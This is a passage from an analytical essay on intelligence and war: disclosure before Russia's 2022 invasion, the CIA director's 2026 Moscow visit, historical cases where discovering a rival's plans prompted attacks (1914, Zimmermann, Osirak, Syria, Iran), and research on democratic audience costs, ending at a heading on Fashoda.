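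Foreign weapons were the more useful result. Gustafson and colleagues report that the intelligence strengthened the case of those in London who wanted to arm Ukraine. In mid-January, Britain began flying in NLAWs, light anti-tank missiles that one soldier can fire. Ukrainian commanders also moved many aircraft and air-defence batteries shortly before the attack, which helps explain why Russia failed to destroy them. These benefits came mostly from intelligence that governments shared secretly. Publishing intelligence may have made it easier to justify the weapons to voters, but it also caused Ukraine to lose investment.

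The officials who ran the effort gave it much of the credit for uniting the allies. Avril Haines, the American director of national intelligence, recalled Biden saying that allies had to see an invasion as plausible before they would start planning for one. Burns said allied leaders had told him that the credibility of American intelligence helped strengthen their solidarity. Both officials were judging their own agencies' work. Until shortly before the invasion, the French and German intelligence services remained unconvinced that it would happen.

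However, governments could prepare for an invasion even if they did not expect one. Germany suspended the new Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline from Russia on 22 February, and the European Union agreed on heavy sanctions within days of the attack. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the EU took more than four months to impose its main economic sanctions. The 2022 invasion was far larger and more open, though, and would have shocked Europe into acting anyway. The early warnings probably made the response faster, since officials had used the winter to draft sanctions, but it is hard to say by how much.

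### Right about the attack, wrong about the war

The CIA expected Kyiv to fall in a week or two at most. It withdrew some of its people from Ukraine and began planning to support an insurgency after a Russian victory, according to The Intercept (2022). A Ukrainian official remembered hearing that Russia would conquer the country in four or five days. One American forecast was 3,000 to 10,000 Russian military deaths.

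It is hard to judge an army by its equipment, and the American government also knew less about Ukraine, its partner, than about Russia. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, admitted that he had been wrong to question the Ukrainians' will to fight. Six months before the invasion, the Afghan army had collapsed faster than American officials expected, which may have made them reluctant to count on another partner.

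Expecting Kyiv to fall in days may have made the invasion easier to predict, because it made Putin's plan look brutal but sensible. The French better understood how damaging the war would be but were worse at judging how likely it was. To get both right, an analyst had to believe that the invasion would go badly and that Putin did not know it. The Americans and British did not have to rely on such reasoning because their sources described the plan itself.

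Putin's own services had excellent access to Ukraine but still misled him, or let him mislead himself. The FSB, Russia's main security service, had many agents there, including some inside Ukraine's security service. It backed a plan in which a fast assault on Kyiv would topple the government in days and FSB officers would help install a new one, according to the newspaper investigation *Russia's Spies Misread Ukraine and Misled Kremlin as War Loomed*. The plan broadly confirms the January warnings about a puppet government. The army packed dress uniforms for a parade and carried supplies for about four days.

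Gustafson and colleagues trace part of the error to the way Russian staffs plan. In a NATO army, staff officers study the enemy and compare several courses of action before the commander chooses one. A Russian commander usually chooses first, and the staff work out how to carry out that choice. Russian intelligence had surveyed Ukrainian opinion and found discontent with the government. Putin seems to have taken this as proof that Ukrainians would not resist, although people who dislike their government may dislike an invading army much more. It is unclear whether his advisers hid their doubts or he ignored them. On 21 February he humiliated his foreign intelligence chief, Sergei Naryshkin, on television for hesitating, which gave his other advisers good reason to keep quiet.

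The war therefore fits Blainey's and Fearon's accounts quite well, because Russian leaders badly overrated their chances. Burns could not have corrected them in November 2021, since American intelligence was making much the same mistake. He could threaten Putin with sanctions but had no grounds for telling him that the attack on Kyiv would fail.

### Satellite images from private companies

Evidence also came from the American company Maxar, which released photographs of the Russian camps throughout the winter. Anyone could compare them with what officials were saying.

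In *Private Eyes in the Sky* (2021), Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos had already used survey experiments to study how commercial satellite images affect public support for leaders and their foreign policies. They found that the images could strengthen or weaken a government's case, depending on whether they supported what the government said. Private companies provide a second source of evidence, and they can reveal things a government would prefer to keep quiet.

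This helps explain why the disclosures worked better on some points than on others. In mid-February Russia said it was sending troops home. British defence intelligence said it saw no sign of this, and commercial photographs supported the British. But the photographs could not show whether Putin had decided to invade, which was where Kyiv, Paris and Berlin disagreed with Washington. The experiments also measured the opinions of ordinary people. Ministers with professional intelligence services may care much less about a company's photograph, though voters' opinions can affect what ministers can do.

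Commercial satellite images also give leaders less control over when a crisis becomes public. The same two researchers wrote in Good Authority that in 1962 the American government had sole control of its photographs of Cuba, which helped Kennedy keep the first days of the crisis secret during an election campaign. A president today might not get those days to think. Commercial satellites could together photograph every place on Earth every few hours, according to a calculation in Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*.

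The companies are only partly independent, however. Days after the invasion, a Ukrainian minister publicly asked several of them for real-time, high-resolution images to help the army fight, according to CNAS's *Boots on the Ground, Eyes in the Sky* (2022). In March 2025 the American government temporarily stopped distributing commercial images to Ukraine to pressure Zelensky to negotiate. If a company's best customer is one of the governments in a dispute, the other side may not see the company as neutral.

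### Ratcliffe in Moscow

On 25 August 2026 another CIA director, John Ratcliffe, flew to Moscow and stayed for eight hours. The Kremlin had said no meetings with American officials were planned that week, but it confirmed the talks the next day (PBS News, *The Kremlin says the CIA director held talks in Moscow*, 2026). President Trump called the trip "semi-routine", and Naryshkin said there was nothing unusual about it. Meduza (2026) reported that it was the first visit by an American intelligence chief since the full-scale war began, and that Ratcliffe was not known to have met Putin.

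American newspapers and broadcasters, relying on unnamed officials, gave very different reasons for the trip. The Irish Times' *CIA director gives bleak assessment of Russia's war in Ukraine* (2026) carried a New York Times report that Ratcliffe had given FSB head Alexander Bortnikov a bleak account of the war. Ratcliffe reportedly urged Russia to make a deal before its military and economic position got worse. According to a Russian-language summary of the same report, he made no threats, and American analysts had long doubted that Putin's advisers gave him a realistic picture. American officials hoped that Putin, a former intelligence officer, would take a CIA director more seriously than a diplomat.

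CBS News' *CIA Director John Ratcliffe warned Russia not to attack NATO* (2026) said that the purpose of Ratcliffe's visit was to deliver that warning, and The Wall Street Journal and Politico mentioned the Baltic states in particular. NBC reported that he wanted Russia to stop sharing intelligence with Iran, which was at war with the United States. The Washington Post said that he went to correct a Russian belief that the war with Iran had exhausted the United States. Axios reported that he proposed a meeting between Trump, Putin and Zelensky. A month later, a German newspaper reported that he had also warned about Russia's economy, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *CIA's Ratcliffe warned Moscow of Soviet-style economic collapse* (2026).

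Ratcliffe could have raised all of these subjects in eight hours, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Making Sense of John Ratcliffe's Trip to Moscow* (2026) says he probably raised several. It also suggests that the trip may really have been meant for an audience outside Moscow. Trump was lukewarm about a Russian sanctions bill that the Senate had passed, and a stern message to Moscow might have helped him head it off while calming nervous Europeans. The officials who briefed reporters may each have stressed the part of the conversation that suited them. Kyrylo Budanov, who runs Zelensky's office, said Ukraine was not the main topic.

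Ratcliffe discussed the trip at a defence conference in California on 5 December. He said Putin had been getting "rosier assessments" of the war than American intelligence supported, Reuters reported in *Russia unlikely to weigh deal to end Ukraine war until spring* (2026). He described the war as virtually a stalemate and expected Ukraine to hold its positions through the winter. His remarks support the New York Times account of what he said in Moscow, but they don't rule out the others. By December, the Times account was also the most flattering, since it presented the trip as an effort to inform Putin and not as a threat or a plea.

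If that account is right, Ratcliffe, unlike Burns, offered Russia an estimate of how the war was going. In Fearon's theory, such information should make a settlement easier. But the United States was helping Ukraine choose targets inside Russia and wanted the war to end, so Putin had reason to discount the estimate. Russian officials could also point out that the CIA had expected Kyiv to fall in 2022. The message also went through Bortnikov, whose agency had been badly wrong about Ukraine and would have had to tell Putin that the Americans were better informed.

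According to Lister (2026), in *Putin misled about battlefield situation, says CIA director*, Ratcliffe wanted Putin to understand what the CIA was telling Trump. Putin may have found that easier to believe than the assessment itself. Even if he rejected the assessment, he could learn from it that Trump's advisers did not expect Ukraine to collapse, and that he should not count on Trump abandoning Ukraine as a lost cause.

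Putin may have seen Burns's visit to Moscow before the invasion as a sign of American weakness. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Putin saw CIA director's Moscow visit as U.S. weakness* (2026) relays a report in The Economist, based on one source, that he did, and that he saw the later visit the same way. This is thin evidence of a private opinion, and a Russian source would have reason to spread the story whether or not it was true. The story is still plausible, because sending a spy chief to a rival's capital to urge a settlement shows how much a government wants one, and a private warning without visible military preparation is weak evidence of resolve.

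The visit had produced no settlement by early December. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told NATO ministers that Russia had not been serious about negotiating, according to people familiar with his remarks. Ratcliffe expected Putin to consider diplomacy only in the spring, and only if Ukraine survived the winter. Putin had more or less promised that Ukraine would fall that winter. Ratcliffe thought Ukrainian strikes on Moscow and St Petersburg might also force Putin to negotiate, because ordinary Russians could see them.

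## When has discovering a rival's plans or weakness led to attack?

The American and British governments exposed Russia's plans in 2022 partly to prevent an attack. Other governments have become more willing to attack after learning what a rival was planning or building. Intelligence can give a government a reason to attack or, if it already has one, show it how to succeed.

### The Anglo-Russian naval talks of 1914

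In spring 1914 Britain and Russia agreed to hold secret talks on how their navies might cooperate in a war. Britain's foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, approved the talks because he feared Russia might otherwise make a deal with Germany, according to *Sir Edward Grey, Germany, and the Origins of the First World War* (Mombauer 2016). But Benno von Siebert, a diplomat at the Russian embassy in London, was secretly copying its correspondence for the German government. In late May a Berlin newspaper reported the plan. On 11 June Grey told Parliament that Britain had made no agreement limiting its freedom to stay out of a European war. This was true, but he avoided the question of whether naval talks were planned, and German leaders knew they were.

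The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, lost the little trust he had in Grey. On 9 July Grey told the German ambassador that British officers had held conversations with the French and Russians "from time to time", but that the governments' hands were free. *1914 July 9* (BottsGreys, 2004) transcribes Grey's record of the meeting. Germany had already promised by then to support Austria against Serbia.

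Bethmann Hollweg explained that promise to his assistant, Kurt Riezler, the day after he gave it. According to Riezler's diary, he called the naval talks, and a rumoured plan to land troops on Germany's Baltic coast, the "last link in a chain". Jarausch (2012), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, shows that he was just as worried about the growth of the Russian army and the decline of Austria, Germany's only dependable ally. (Some historians suspect that Riezler rewrote his entries for July 1914 later.)

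Bethmann Hollweg still rejected a preventive war after the leak. On 4 June, after the newspaper story, he told a Bavarian diplomat that Germany's position was bad but that such a war "would topple several thrones". The leak also did not convince him that Britain would fight. On 23 July he assured the emperor that Britain was unlikely to join a war immediately. But he seems to have taken the talks as a sign that Germany's position would keep getting worse, an expectation that makes a preventive attack more attractive. In 1918 he admitted that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense", and cited the generals' claim that Germany could still avoid defeat in 1914 but not two years later.

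Mombauer argues that German leaders would have gone ahead whatever Britain did. That is probably true of the generals, whose case rested on Russian railways and troop numbers. Bethmann Hollweg was more cautious, and the leak probably made him more willing to take a risk in July that he had refused in June. But the army's reports on Russia gave him much the same reason, so he might well have taken the risk anyway.

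The stolen papers were genuine but gave Berlin a one-sided picture, because a source in the Russian embassy was better placed to report what Russia hoped to get from Britain than how far Britain would go. The British and Russian navies had signed nothing when war broke out. *Détente 1914* (Otte 2013) describes a secret visit to Germany that Grey's private secretary was planning for that summer, as British and German officials tried to improve relations.

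### The Zimmermann telegram

In January 1917 Germany's foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance, and help recovering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, if the United States entered the First World War. Britain had cut Germany's undersea cables, so the Germans sent the coded message over American diplomatic lines, which ran through London. British codebreakers were secretly reading American messages too. They staged a deception to pass the telegram to the Americans without revealing this, and the American government did not learn that Britain had been reading its messages until the 1930s, according to Ehrman's (2013) review of Thomas Boghardt's book *The Zimmermann Telegram*.

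The text of the Zimmermann Telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance if the United States entered the war, reached Washington on 24 February 1917. Newspapers printed it on 1 March, and the United States declared war five weeks later. But Germany had already announced unrestricted submarine warfare on 31 January, meaning its submarines would sink merchant ships without warning, including neutral ones. President Wilson broke off diplomatic relations three days later. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Remembering the Zimmermann Telegram and the U.S. Entry Into World War I* recounts that German leaders had expected the submarines to bring the United States into the war. They thought they could win before an American army arrived.

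Boghardt concludes that the uproar over the Zimmermann telegram was short and changed few minds, and that Wilson asked for war because of German submarine attacks. The National Constitution Center's *How one telegram helped to lead America toward war* gives the telegram more weight, calling it a turning point in the debate that brought the president and Congress together.

The events of March support Boghardt. Three days after the telegram appeared, a small group of senators still managed to block Wilson's bill to arm American merchant ships. Wilson's cabinet united behind war only on 20 March, after submarines had sunk three more American ships. The telegram also described what Germany would do if the Americans fought, so it gave them no new attack to forestall. It probably made the war more popular, especially after Zimmermann ended suspicions of a British forgery by admitting he had sent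 it.

### Iraq's reactor and Syria's

Intelligence about an unfinished weapon can make an attack more or less likely, depending on what it reveals. Suppose that a rival's nuclear bomb would do a state 100 units of harm, that attacking the programme would do the state 30 units of harm, and that the rival has a 50 per cent chance of finishing the bomb before the state can attack again. If the state knows about only some of the factories, an attack might have a 40 per cent chance of stopping the bomb. It would then prevent 20 units of harm on average, less than the 30 it causes. If spies find the remaining factories and raise that chance to 90 per cent, attacking prevents 45 units and becomes worthwhile. But if they also discover that the work is going slowly, and that the rival has only a 10 per cent chance of finishing in time, attacking now prevents just 9 units.

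On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad. The reactor's existence was public knowledge. France had sold it to Iraq openly, Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and international inspectors had visited the site that January. Intelligence mattered more for timing the attack than for discovering the reactor. The Israeli government expected Iraq to load the reactor with fuel within months, after which bombing it might spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

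The heads of the Mossad and Israeli military intelligence opposed the raid, partly because they thought an Iraqi bomb was years away. The prime minister, Menachem Begin, had the same reports but was less willing to accept the risk. He also faced an election three weeks later and might have lost to a party more reluctant to attack.

The raid destroyed the reactor but made Iraq's later work harder to detect. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) and found that the nuclear programme had been drifting before the attack. Afterwards Saddam Hussein began a secret and much more determined effort to enrich uranium for weapons. Foreign governments discovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

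Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor is a clearer case of intelligence prompting an attack. In March 2007 Mossad agents reportedly copied photographs from a computer belonging to the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. The photographs showed a nearly complete reactor, similar to one in North Korea, inside an ordinary-looking building near the Euphrates. Israel had only begun to suspect that Syria had a reactor project. Without the discovery, it would have had no reason to attack that building and no way to identify it.

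Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. The CIA was confident that it was a reactor but much less confident that Syria had a weapons programme, because it had found no plant for extracting plutonium from the fuel. Bush refused to attack on that evidence. He suggested exposing the site and demanding that Syria dismantle it. Olmert thought this would give Syria time to protect the reactor, and on 6 September Israel bombed it. Both leaders accepted the same photographs, but a Syrian bomb would have threatened Israel far more than the United States.

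Secrecy may have prevented a wider war. Israel did not admit to the raid until 2018, which let Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, pretend he had lost nothing that required retaliation. If Bush had published the photographs first, Assad would have found it harder to ignore the attack.

### Deciding not to attack

Kennedy's government considered attacking China's nuclear sites before China had a bomb. In July 1963 Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials kept studying the idea after Kennedy's death, as William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000).

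Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the most influential argument against attacking. He thought a small Chinese arsenal would change little, because China would still fear the far larger American one. He also thought an attack would only delay the bomb, since the United States might not know where all the important sites were.

In August 1964 satellite photographs showed that a nuclear test site at Lop Nor, in western China, was almost ready. On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack. China tested one on 16 October.

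American intelligence had made an attack on China look possible, but the intelligence was less complete than it seemed. Analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium and wrongly believed that a plant at Baotou was producing it, but the bomb used enriched uranium. An attack on the sites that worried the Americans most could therefore have started a war without stopping the test.

In 2007, new intelligence suggested that there was more time to deal with Iran. In December, American agencies reported with high confidence that Iran had stopped designing nuclear weapons in 2003. It was still enriching uranium, but they thought it would probably not have enough for a bomb until between 2010 and 2015. Bush wrote in his memoirs that the report constrained him, because he could not easily justify bombing a country that his own agencies said had no active weapons programme. But he might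 not have attacked even without the report, since he already had wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and good reason to avoid a third.

### The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

By May 2025 Iran had about 409 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitored its declared sites. With further enrichment, that would have been enough for about nine bombs. No other country without nuclear weapons was enriching uranium to that level. The IAEA complained that Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites, but the agency had no credible sign of a current, organised weapons programme.

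American intelligence agencies agreed that the stockpile was alarming. But in March Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the programme he suspended in 2003.

Israel attacked on 13 June. Its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran had recently taken steps to turn its uranium into weapons and could have a bomb within a year, perhaps within months. American analysts reportedly thought Iran would need up to three years to build a bomb and be able to deliver it. President Trump dismissed Gabbard's testimony, saying he thought Iran had been very close to having a bomb. On 22 June, American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites.

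The two governments largely agreed about the size of Iran's uranium stockpile, which inspectors could weigh. They disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a bomb and how long the remaining work would take. Either side could cite the inspectors' figures, because a large stockpile shortened the time Iran would need but didn't show what Khamenei wanted.

Intelligence did much more to make the Israeli attack feasible. Israeli agents had smuggled drones into Iran and located Iranian commanders and nuclear scientists, many of whom Israel killed in the first hours. Israel had also damaged Iran's air defences in 2024 and knew how weak they were, which gave it a reason to attack before Iran could repair them.

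In July 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which it accused of helping its attackers. Whether or not the accusation was fair, the attack gave Iran a strong reason to fear the exposure that inspections bring. Inspectors could no longer check where the enriched uranium was, so outsiders knew less about the material that had alarmed them than they had before the attack.

On 28 February 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed Khamenei. Trump said that Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme and was developing missiles that could soon reach the United States. Gabbard contradicted the first claim in written testimony to the Senate in March, saying that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capacity since the 2025 attacks. The second claim was hard to reconcile with the Defense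 Intelligence Agency's 2025 estimate that Iran would need until 2035 to develop such a missile if it chose to.

The IAEA could not rule out hidden work. Its director, Rafael Grossi, said after the attack that the agency had no evidence that Iran was building a bomb, but that the stockpile and the lack of access were serious concerns. Such uncertainty can make an attack more likely, because inspectors cannot correct a government that expects the worst.

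American officials also described the attack as preemptive. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Israel was about to strike and that Iran would then have attacked American forces, so the United States had to act first. By Rubio's account, the danger came from an ally's plan. Reuters reported that Pentagon officials had told congressional staff they had no intelligence that Iran intended to attack first.

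Intelligence does seem to have determined the timing of the attack. The New York Times reported that the CIA learned Khamenei would meet senior officials in Tehran that Saturday morning, and that the attackers changed their schedule to strike while they were together. The public evidence for a new nuclear danger was much weaker than the intelligence about where Iran's leaders would be.

### Knowing one's own stakes

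The debate over China in 1964 was partly about how much a Chinese bomb would matter to the United States, a question that intelligence from Beijing could not have answered. In Sorokin and Winter's model, the risk of disaster grows until one side gives way. The side that gives way gets 1, the other gets 1 plus whatever winning is worth to it, and both get nothing if disaster comes first. In this model, it can matter a great deal whether a side knows better what winning is worth to it.

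Suppose winning could be worth anything from 0 to 10 to each side, with every value equally likely. If neither side knows what winning is worth to it, each acts as if the value were 5, and they avoid disaster 29 per cent of the time. If each side privately learns its own value, they avoid disaster 53 per cent of the time, because a side with little to gain gives way sooner.

In this model, if hotlines or better early warning slow the growth of the danger, the chance of disaster stays the same because both sides hold out longer. Raising the value of winning makes disaster more likely.

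When two sides start equal and only one learns slightly more about its own stakes, peace still becomes more likely, by about half as much as if both had learned. When they start unequal, learning more can make peace less likely. In one example, winning is worth between 0 and 1 to each side. One side knows its exact value, while the other knows little more than the average and usually gives way almost at once, so peace is nearly certain. If the second side also learns its exact value, it sometimes has reason to hold out, and the chance of peace falls to 87 per cent. Such a confrontation could unfold in several ways, and Sorokin and Winter choose among them by assuming a tiny chance that either side will never give way.

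The model is about knowledge of one's own stakes, and neither side learns anything about the other, so it applies to spying only by analogy. It also treats disaster as an accident that neither side chooses, whereas Israel and the United States chose to attack. The closest case is the American debate about China, in which officials decided that preventing the bomb mattered less to them than they had feared. Nothing in the model corresponds to the photographs of Syria's reactor, which gave Israel a target.

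## Do open societies make more credible threats?

Democracies debate war in public, so a rival can learn something about their resolve without spies. This might ease the problem Fearon described, that a reluctant government can make the same threats as a determined one. Some political scientists think open politics makes bluffs risky or easy to spot. Others think it produces so much talk that a rival can't tell which statements matter.

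### Why a rival might believe a democracy

Fearon developed the idea of audience costs in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). In his model, each leader can attack, back down or escalate, and the penalty for backing down rises as the public confrontation goes on. Suppose war would leave a leader 20 worse off than giving way. She would give way, and a rival who knew this would ignore her threats. If voters' punishment for retreating from a public threat would leave her 30 worse off, she would rather fight, so the rival must take her seriously. But if the rival's leader has committed himself in the same way, they may end up in a war that neither wanted at the start.

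Fearon expected the penalty for backing down from a threat to be higher in democracies, where elections make leaders easier to remove. It is less clear why voters would punish a bluff, since bluffing is sometimes sensible. Fearon assumed that voters care about national honour. Another possible explanation is that they see a failed threat as a sign of incompetence.

Kenneth Schultz argues that opposition parties help foreign governments judge whether a democracy's threats are credible. An opposition party wants to win the next election, so it gains by attacking an unpopular war but has little to gain by attacking a popular one. Foreign governments can therefore infer from its position how much support the government has. Its endorsement makes a threat more believable, while its criticism may expose a bluff. If he is right, democracies should make threats less often but succeed more often when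 they do.

### How targets responded

By contrast, an older argument about democracy implies that rivals should doubt democratic leaders' threats and resist them more often, because leaders who answer to voters find war riskier. Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*, tested the two arguments against each other using 1,654 militarized disputes from 1816 to 1980. He recorded whether the target answered the first move with a threat, display or use of force of its own.

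Targets were less likely to respond with military action when the challenger was a democracy. For two neighbouring minor powers in a dispute over policy, he estimated the chance of a military response at 43 per cent if the challenger was not a democracy and 34 per cent if it was. When a major power challenged a minor one, the figures were 34 and 25 per cent. A democratic minor power therefore faced about the same chance of a military response as a non-democratic major power.

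The difference was no longer statistically significant when Schultz included disputes during the world wars. A more serious worry is that democratic leaders may target countries that are likely to give way, to win easy victories before an election. Schultz checked this by controlling for each country's general tendency to resist. The estimated effect shrank by about a third, a change that chance could explain. This check would detect democracies choosing countries that usually give way, but not democracies choosing a moment when an ordinary country happened to be weak.

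Schultz's own model shows why we can infer little from the result about how often democracies go to war. As audience costs rise from a low level, leaders who would have backed down start to fight, and war can become more likely. Targets stop resisting only when the costs are high enough to make every threat genuine.

### What voters say they would do

Michael Tomz tested the first link in Fearon's argument in a survey experiment published in 2007. He told Americans about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the US president stayed out, and in the other the president threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat, although the invasion and the American inaction were the same in both versions. People who disapproved mentioned the president's inconsistency, lost credibility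 and incompetence.

The penalty grew if the president retreated after fighting had begun, but Tomz found no evidence that a show of force beforehand increased it. According to *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, this fits Fearon's model badly, because leaders in that model prove their resolve by gradually raising the penalty for retreat before any fighting starts.

Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz later showed that the penalty for backing down shrinks dramatically when the president says new information made retreat the wiser choice. In 2016, Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger pointed out that only one of Tomz's two presidents threatened war, so the two differ in more than consistency. They measured reactions to the threat and to the inconsistency separately, and found that some respondents were punishing the president for having made the threat at all. They concluded that earlier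 experiments may have exaggerated how much people care about inconsistency.

The disapproval measured in surveys also makes threats more credible only if leaders fear it. *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) considers expectations and institutions as well as voters' attitudes. Survey respondents are almost certain to notice a broken threat they have just read about, but a real president has months to shift voters' attention to other issues.

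### Looking for the penalty in real crises

In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) searched crises since 1945 for cases in which audience costs mattered and studied the most promising ones closely. They found no clear case in which the public opposed force before the threat and then punished the leader for not using it.

The clearest ultimatum came in October 1956, after Egypt had nationalised the Suez Canal. Britain and France gave Egypt and Israel twelve hours to pull back from the canal. Egypt refused, and British and French forces attacked but stopped within days under American financial pressure. Before the ultimatum, in September, 49 per cent of British respondents had opposed issuing one and 34 per cent had supported it. After the ceasefire, 53 per cent agreed with Prime Minister Anthony Eden's handling of the crisis. Eden resigned in January because of ill health,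 and his party increased its majority at the next election. Critics attacked him mainly for invading and for lying about it. A minority in his own party complained that he had not finished the invasion, but they had wanted a hard line from the start. Suez is an odd example of an empty threat, though, because Britain bombed Egypt and landed troops.

The Suez crisis is weaker evidence for Schultz than it first appears. Egypt's president, Nasser, dropped a plan to go into hiding and lead a guerrilla war after seeing film of a huge anti-war rally in London. But the rally took place on 4 November, several days after he had rejected the British and French ultimatum, so only Labour's earlier opposition could have influenced that decision.

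American voters turned against President Carter when Iran held American diplomats hostage in 1979–81. But 58 per cent already wanted stronger action in January 1980, three months before his most explicit threat of force. They seem to have blamed him for a weak policy, regardless of what he had threatened. He had earlier warned Iran, sometimes privately, not to harm the hostages or put them on trial, and those warnings apparently worked.

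Snyder and Borghard also argue that leaders rarely make threats clear enough for anyone to show that they backed down, and instead warn of "grave consequences" without saying when or how they would act. Marc Trachtenberg's 2012 historical review reached a similar conclusion. According to the course notes *Audience costs*, he chose great-power crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. For each of about a dozen crises, he asked whether the adversary had understood that fear of the public would make it hard for a democratic leader to back down. He found little evidence that this understanding was crucial in any of them.

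Defenders of the theory reply that historians should not expect to see leaders incur audience costs. If the penalty is large, only leaders who mean to fight will risk it, and the others may stay deliberately vague because they fear it. Slantchev added in his 2012 response to Trachtenberg that the theory does not specify whether democracies can generate higher audience costs. The model requires only that a leader would be punished for backing down, and the claim about elections is a separate assumption.

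These replies protect the theory from disproof but make it less important. If leaders nearly always avoid committing themselves, rivals will seldom learn much from audience costs. Snyder and Borghard also point out that a penalty can influence leaders only if they run some risk of incurring it, and that leaders do sometimes abandon threats publicly.

### Recoding the disputes

In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser found that the standard datasets contain few threats of the kind the theory is about. For example, if a coastguard seizes foreign fishing boats and the boats' government sends no warships, the data can record a challenge that the target did not resist, even though nobody made a threat. The measure of success was also misleading, because a target can refuse a demand without making any military move.

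"The Illusion of Democratic Credibility" (Downes and Sechser, 2012) uses Sechser's list of about 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded something of another and threatened force. Democracies' threats succeeded no more often than those of other states. This badly weakens Schultz's statistical result, because these cases are much closer to the situation his theory describes than the ones he used.

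When a democracy's threat fails, that is only weak evidence that its rival disbelieved it, because a leader may believe a threat and still refuse. Yugoslavia's president, Slobodan Milosevic, rejected American terms for Kosovo in 1999, and Snyder and Borghard think he preferred losing a war to conceding without one. If democracies tend to demand more than other states do, their threats could be more credible without succeeding more often.

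Jessica Weeks had already questioned the democratic advantage in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008). She argued that a dictator also has an audience if powerful colleagues can act together to remove him and foreigners can see that they might. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, and the risks he had taken over Cuba were among their complaints. Weeks found that most kinds of autocracy did as well as democracies in militarized disputes. The main exceptions were regimes in which one person controls those who might otherwise punish him. But she used the same measure of resistance as Schultz, so Downes and Sechser's criticism applies to her results too.

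### A free press and peace

A free press could matter more than elections. Schultz describes an argument by Eric Siegel that a free press informs foreign governments about a country's forces, its aims and the strength of its opposition, so dangerous uncertainty never develops. In 1997, Douglas Van Belle gave a different explanation for why countries with free presses seldom kill each other's soldiers. He argued that reporters in each country treat officials in the other as legitimate sources, which makes it harder for either government to demonize the other.

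These explanations are difficult to separate from democracy itself. Schultz cites a comparison in which measures of press freedom and democracy agreed 86 per cent of the time, so telling their effects apart depends on the few countries where the two differ. A free press also informs voters, who may restrain their government whether or not foreigners follow the coverage. Bell's finding that countries open to foreign reporters start fewer conflicts has the same ambiguity.

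Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, estimated each country's audience costs and found that they depend partly on press freedom. Higher audience costs encouraged a state to start disputes, presumably because its rivals were more likely to give way, but led to more peace overall. The estimates come from fitting a model of escalation to states' behavior, so they show how large the costs would have to be if the model is right. They cannot establish that leaders had these costs in mind.

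### Nasser reads the Israeli newspapers

Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord studied seven crises, from the War of 1812 to the Chinese–Soviet border clashes of 1969, and judged that neither side wanted war in any of them. Four led to war anyway. According to The Wilson Quarterly's summary of their 1999 article, openness often made matters worse, its effect in 1914 was unclear, and in one case secrecy seems to have helped ease tensions. Cases like these are well suited to finding misunderstandings, but they can't show how many quarrels never became crises because each side could see what the other wanted.

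In the spring of 1967, Egypt's rulers could follow Israeli politics in the newspapers. On 12 May a news agency quoted an unnamed Israeli source threatening action to topple the government of Syria, Egypt's ally. The next day the Soviet Union told Egypt that Israeli troops were massing near Syria. The report was false, and an Egyptian general who went to look found no sign of the troops, but the threats in the press made the story easier to believe. Nasser sent his army into the Sinai and told the UN force there to leave. On 22 May he closed the Straits of Tiran, Israel's sea route to the south, although Israel had said since 1957 that a closure would entitle it to fight.

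Israel's public debate then made it look weak. The cabinet split over whether to attack, and the prime minister, Levi Eshkol, stumbled through a radio speech on 28 May while newspapers called for him to give up the defence ministry. Finel and Lord think that reports of this division encouraged Nasser to believe he could safely prolong the crisis for political gain, but Israel attacked on 5 June.

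Both messages had some truth in them. Israeli leaders were threatening Syria, and they were divided about Egypt. But the official warning about the straits was clear, and Nasser ignored it. The most damaging false report came from the Soviet government, not from an Israeli newspaper. In a speech that July, Nasser claimed that he had put the chance of war at 20 per cent when he moved his troops, and had thought it certain once Moshe Dayan joined the Israeli cabinet at the start of June. He had reason to claim foresight after a disastrous defeat. But if the claim is even partly true, he read the most important piece of Israeli political news correctly, though too late to retreat easily.

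Egypt's secrecy also made it harder to see how much pressure Nasser was under. His generals were pressing him hard to confront Israel, as King Hussein's were in Jordan, but American and Israeli intelligence noticed the pressure on Hussein much more.

Saddam Hussein made a similar mistake about the United States before the 1991 Gulf War. According to Lord's *Fewer Secrets, Fewer Wars?*, Saddam saw weak support in Congress and among the public for expelling his army from Kuwait, and boasted that Americans would not tolerate a costly war. The divisions were real, and by Schultz's logic he was right to find the threat less convincing because of them, but he wrongly concluded that a divided country would not fight.

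### Fashoda

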